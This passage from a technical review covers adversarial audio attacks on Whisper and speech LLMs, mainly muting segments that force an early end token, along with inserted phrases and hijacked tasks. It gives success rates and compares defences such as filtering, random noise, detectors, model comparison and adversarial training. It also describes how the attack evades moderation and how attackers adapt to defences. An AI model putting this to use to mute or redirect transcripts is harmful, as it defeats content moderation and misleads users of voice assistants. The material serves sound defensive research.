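| Car at 40–50 mph | 66 dB | 83.3% | – | 73.3% |

The replaced transcripts are the closest evidence for muting, because they also depend on an early end token. On Whisper base, the attack succeeded in at least 85% of trials in each room.

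The attacker's loudspeaker was only 10 centimetres from the microphone in trials that replaced the transcript, and 20 centimetres in trials that added phrases. The trials in the two rooms used only two speech clips and the car trials used only one, so most trials repeated the same speech. Liu and colleagues also tested Whisper base with five people speaking live and report high success rates.

The adversarial sounds imitated a phone notification or a car horn. Listeners rated them between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real background sounds. A bystander might therefore notice something odd but probably would not recognise it as an attack.

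Compression is another gap in the evidence. Online platforms often recompress uploaded audio, but no study has measured what MP3 or a similar format does to a muting segment. Wong and Shen tried mu-law, a method from telephony that makes quiet sounds louder relative to loud ones before storing them with fewer bits. For a sample $x$ between −1 and 1, the compressed value is

$$\mu(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1 + 255\,|x|)}{\ln 256}$$

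The mute rate stayed at 100%, whether the audio was only compressed or the compression was then reversed. Compression alone makes the adversarial segment louder relative to the speech. It raises a segment sample of 0.005 to 0.148 and a speech sample of 0.5 only to 0.876, so the speech goes from 100 times as loud as the segment to about 6 times. Reversing the formula restores the original sound unless the software has also rounded the values, and the paper's formulas include no rounding. The test therefore gives little evidence about MP3, which discards parts of the sound that people can hardly hear.

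Long recordings limit the attack on Whisper. A single adversarial segment at the start of an hour-long recording directly affects only the first 30-second window, which is less than 1% of the recording. Nobody has tested repeated segments. A short clip or voice message can fit in one window, so a single segment can affect all of it.

### Hiding speech from moderation and from eavesdroppers

Raina and colleagues name one harmful use of the attack and one beneficial use. The harmful use is evading moderation on platforms that transcribe uploaded audio and scan the text for hate speech or other banned content. If the transcript is empty, the scan finds nothing, though people can still hear every word. Ma and colleagues describe the same risk for speech LLMs. The attack suits this use well because the uploader controls the file and can learn an audio segment for a known model in advance.

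Other attacks could instead cause a platform to remove harmless speech. Olivier and Raj, in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, point out that an attacker could make Whisper transcribe such speech as hateful text.

Muting has a beneficial use in protecting privacy. Someone might intercept recordings and transcribe them automatically to search for personal information, and Raina and colleagues suggest that speakers could add a muting segment to jam the transcription.

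Protecting speech from an eavesdropper's transcription is harder than evading moderation, because the speaker doesn't know which model the eavesdropper will use. A segment made for Whisper medium offers no protection if the eavesdropper uses Whisper small. The speaker also has to choose one segment in advance, and it must work against every attempt. An eavesdropper who gets an empty transcript can cut off the first few seconds, try another model or wait for a newer one. The segment would also prevent useful transcription, such as captions for a deaf recipient.

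A sound that only causes transcription errors may protect privacy better than one that mutes the model, since the fixed disturbance in *Whispering Under the Eaves* worked on several commercial services. But it leaves some words readable, which successful muting would prevent.

### Blocking an early end token

Whisper's existing safeguards check for repeated text and low confidence, so a confidently predicted end token does not trigger them. Raina and colleagues left defences to future work, and neither they nor Wong and Shen mention a response from OpenAI.

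A simple proposal is to run a separate speech detector and forbid the end token at the first word's position whenever it detects speech. The decoder then shares the probability among the other tokens:

$$P'(j) = \frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_{i \neq \text{eot}} e^{\ell_i}} \qquad \text{for every token } j \text{ except the end token}$$

In the earlier example of "the train leaves at noon", the segment gave the end token a score of 11 and "the" a score of 9. With the end token forbidden, "the" has a probability of 95.2%, about the same as without an attack. But the segment may still give the end token the highest score at the next position, which would leave a transcript of one word. Wong and Shen showed that an attacker can train for this with a looser objective that accepts a word or two before the end token.

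The rule therefore has to cover more than the first word. It could require at least one word for every second of detected speech, but this would force the model to output words that nobody said when someone speaks slowly or when the detector classifies music as speech. That could seriously worsen an existing problem, since Whisper already produces made-up text for recordings without speech. A safer version would leave the transcript empty but flag it for a second model or a person to check. No study has measured how well either version works against a muting segment.

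Rules against early stopping would not prevent an attacker from changing the model's task. If an adversarial segment makes Whisper translate French instead of transcribing it, the output is a full English text of normal length, and the end token comes where it should. Ma and colleagues call such attacks harder to detect than muting for a similar reason. Checking whether the output is in the expected language would catch this attack, but it wouldn't catch an extra English sentence at the start of an English transcript, or a speech LLM that replies in the right language but to the wrong request.

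### Cutting or changing the audio

Because a muting segment works best at the very start of a recording, software could cut off the opening before transcription. If the cut removes the whole segment, the model receives ordinary speech. In recordings without a segment, the cut may remove real words. At the speaking rate in LibriSpeech, a 0.64-second cut removes about two words, and a 3.2-second cut removes about nine. Using a speech detector to cut only the audio before speech begins would keep those words, but the detector might classify the segment as speech.

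Shifting the audio would be less disruptive than cutting it, but an attacker can prepare for shifts. Wong and Shen's segments still muted 80.9% of recordings on tiny.en and 86.6% on small.en when placed 0.2 seconds after the start. Liu and colleagues trained their prefixes with random silence before and after them so that they would still work when shifted.

Wong and Shen also tested a low-pass filter, which weakens frequencies above a chosen cutoff. Audio sampled 16,000 times per second contains frequencies up to 8 kHz. They placed the filter in front of tiny.en and used a segment with a loudness limit of 0.005.

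| Cutoff | Mute rate with the segment | Word error rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| no filter | 100% | 56.9% |
| 7.5 kHz | 99.5% | 56.4% |
| 7.25 kHz | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| 7 kHz | 35.0% | 56.2% |
| 6.5 kHz | 37.0% | 57.0% |
| 6 kHz | 55.5% | 56.9% |
| 5.5 kHz | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| 5 kHz | 55.0% | 56.3% |

The best cutoff, 7 kHz, prevents almost two-thirds of the muting and does not seem to reduce accuracy. But the error rate without an attack is about ten times what Raina and colleagues measured for tiny.en on TED talks, perhaps because Wong and Shen counted differences in punctuation and capitals. Such errors could hide a small loss of accuracy. Lower cutoffs remove more of the segment but, oddly, work less well. Since most of the paper's results come from single runs, 7 kHz may not be the best choice for another segment.

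Wong and Shen did not test an attacker who knew about the filter. Such an attacker could apply the same filter while learning the segment, so that the segment relies on lower frequencies. Liu and colleagues similarly trained their prefixes with random cutoffs between 4 and 8 kHz, and those prefixes worked through real loudspeakers.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested three other changes on their "Hey Qwen" sound, using both the original file and the version recorded by the iPhone:

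- **Changing the sample rate.** Every change they tried stopped the recorded version, but the original survived changes of 20% in either direction.
- **Noise reduction.** Only the strongest setting stopped the recorded version, and the original still succeeded 70% of the time.
- **Neural compression.** EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio and rebuilds it, stopped the recorded version at all five settings. The original succeeded only at the highest-quality setting, half the time.

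The sound in these tests was not a muting segment, and its makers had not designed it to withstand any of the three changes. Sadasivan and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows about EnCodec could adapt. They don't report how much each change would harm the transcription of ordinary speech.

Liu and colleagues suggest adding short clicks or claps to the start of the audio. They report, without giving figures, that this noticeably lowers their attack's success, whereas steady noise hardly affects it. The clicks would make ordinary transcripts somewhat worse and delay live transcription.

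### Smoothing with random noise

Randomised smoothing adds fresh random noise to every recording before the model receives it. The noise can disrupt an adversarial sound that depends on exact sample values. With a segment in front, the model receives

$$\mathbf{x}' = (\tilde{\mathbf{x}} \oplus \mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{n}, \qquad n_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Olivier and Raj tested this on Whisper base. They attacked it with a separate noise for each recording, which aimed only to cause errors and was 35 or 40 decibels quieter than the speech. The table gives word error rates.

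| Condition | No smoothing | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.4% | 9.6% | 18.9% |
| Attack at 35 dB | 90.3% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| Attack at 40 dB | 80.4% | 21.4% | 27.8% |

The weaker smoothing removes most of the attack's damage but almost triples the error rate on ordinary speech. The stronger smoothing does worse in every row. Olivier and Raj attacked the smoothed model but don't say whether the attack allowed for the random noise. They suggest that a larger Whisper model might lose less accuracy.

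Smoothing might work well against the original muting segments. Their samples never exceed 0.02 in amplitude, so noise with σ = 0.02 has at least as much power as the segment. Nobody has tested this, and an attacker could respond by making the segment louder or training it with the same kind of noise. The guarantees for smoothing wouldn't rule out these responses, because they cover only disturbances below a certain total size.

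### Detecting the sound

A detector could check the first second of each recording for sounds that resemble neither speech nor ordinary background noise. Liu and colleagues also propose comparing the openings of many recordings to find repeats, since a universal sound is the same every time. However, an attacker can learn a new universal sound for Whisper tiny in half an hour, so a list of known sounds would soon go out of date. The main drawback is false alarms, particularly when an attack imitates a notification tone that many real recordings contain.

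Neither proposal has published results for muting segments, but *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* tests detectors against hidden instructions in audio. One method, in which the speech LLM is asked to judge its own response, caught 28% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings. At those rates, if a platform received 100,000 recordings and 100 contained an attack, the method would flag 28 of them and 3,996 harmless recordings, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

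Other detectors in the same study examine the model's internal response. One hides part of the encoded audio and measures how much the output probabilities change, because adversarial sounds tend to be fragile. Another looks for unusual attention patterns, which did separate attacked recordings from harmless ones. A muting segment might leave a similar trace because it dominates the model's first prediction. The operator would need access to the model's internals and a separate alarm threshold for each model.

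### Comparing several models

Comparing transcripts from different models can expose an attack, because something is wrong if one model returns nothing and another writes a full transcript. Raina and colleagues propose this defence, and their finding that adversarial segments don't transfer between Whisper sizes supports it. They also note that running several models multiplies the computation and that few deployed systems do so. Running the second model only after an empty or unusually short transcript could require much less computation.

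The second model should have a different design, because segments trained jointly against two Whisper models muted both. Liu and colleagues suggest pairing an attention-based decoder such as Whisper's with a CTC decoder and rejecting transcripts that disagree. A CTC model is useful for detecting muting, since Lu and colleagues could almost never make one return an empty transcript. It helps less against other attacks, because Liu and colleagues' prefixes also insert phrases into CTC models' transcripts.

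One of their demonstrations shows how comparing transcripts from two systems could expose an attack. They asked a Whisper-based voice assistant for the capital of the United States while a loudspeaker played a prefix. The assistant's transcript began with "Give me a wrong answer", and the assistant replied with Albuquerque. Zoom transcribed the same conversation without the added sentence. This is a single case, and they had not tried to mislead Zoom.

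Comparing two models' outputs can also detect task control if both models are supposed to do the same task. But ordinary disagreements between the models would cause false alarms, especially in translation, where two correct outputs can share few words.

### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training changes the model instead of its input. Developers repeatedly look for a segment that misleads the current model, then adjust the weights so that the model writes the correct transcript $\mathbf{y}$ anyway:

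$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert \tilde{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{F}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}} \oplus \mathbf{x};\theta),\, \mathbf{y}\big)\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the loudness limit and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error of the transcript. The inner search is expensive, because each change to the weights can make the old segment useless. Developers would have to update existing segments for a few steps instead of starting again, which might leave the model open to stronger ones. They would also have to choose the segments' length and loudness, and an attacker could go beyond either limit.

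Liu and colleagues propose this defence for their prefixes but warn that it could make ordinary transcripts worse. Olivier and Raj, however, suggest that it might help a model cope with new kinds of speech. No study has tried it against a muting segment. *TransferBreaker* uses a training defence to protect fine-tuned copies of a public model from noises made using the original. In tests, attackers who knew about that defence overcame part of the protection.

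Some defences steer a speech LLM's responses without retraining it, but they often address a different danger. *SARSteer* (2025) describes a method that makes these models more likely to refuse harmful spoken requests. When those requests also contained adversarial noise, the method cut their success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 24.4% to 6.0%. A refusal doesn't help a user whose speech has been muted, and the method isn't designed to restore the missing transcript.
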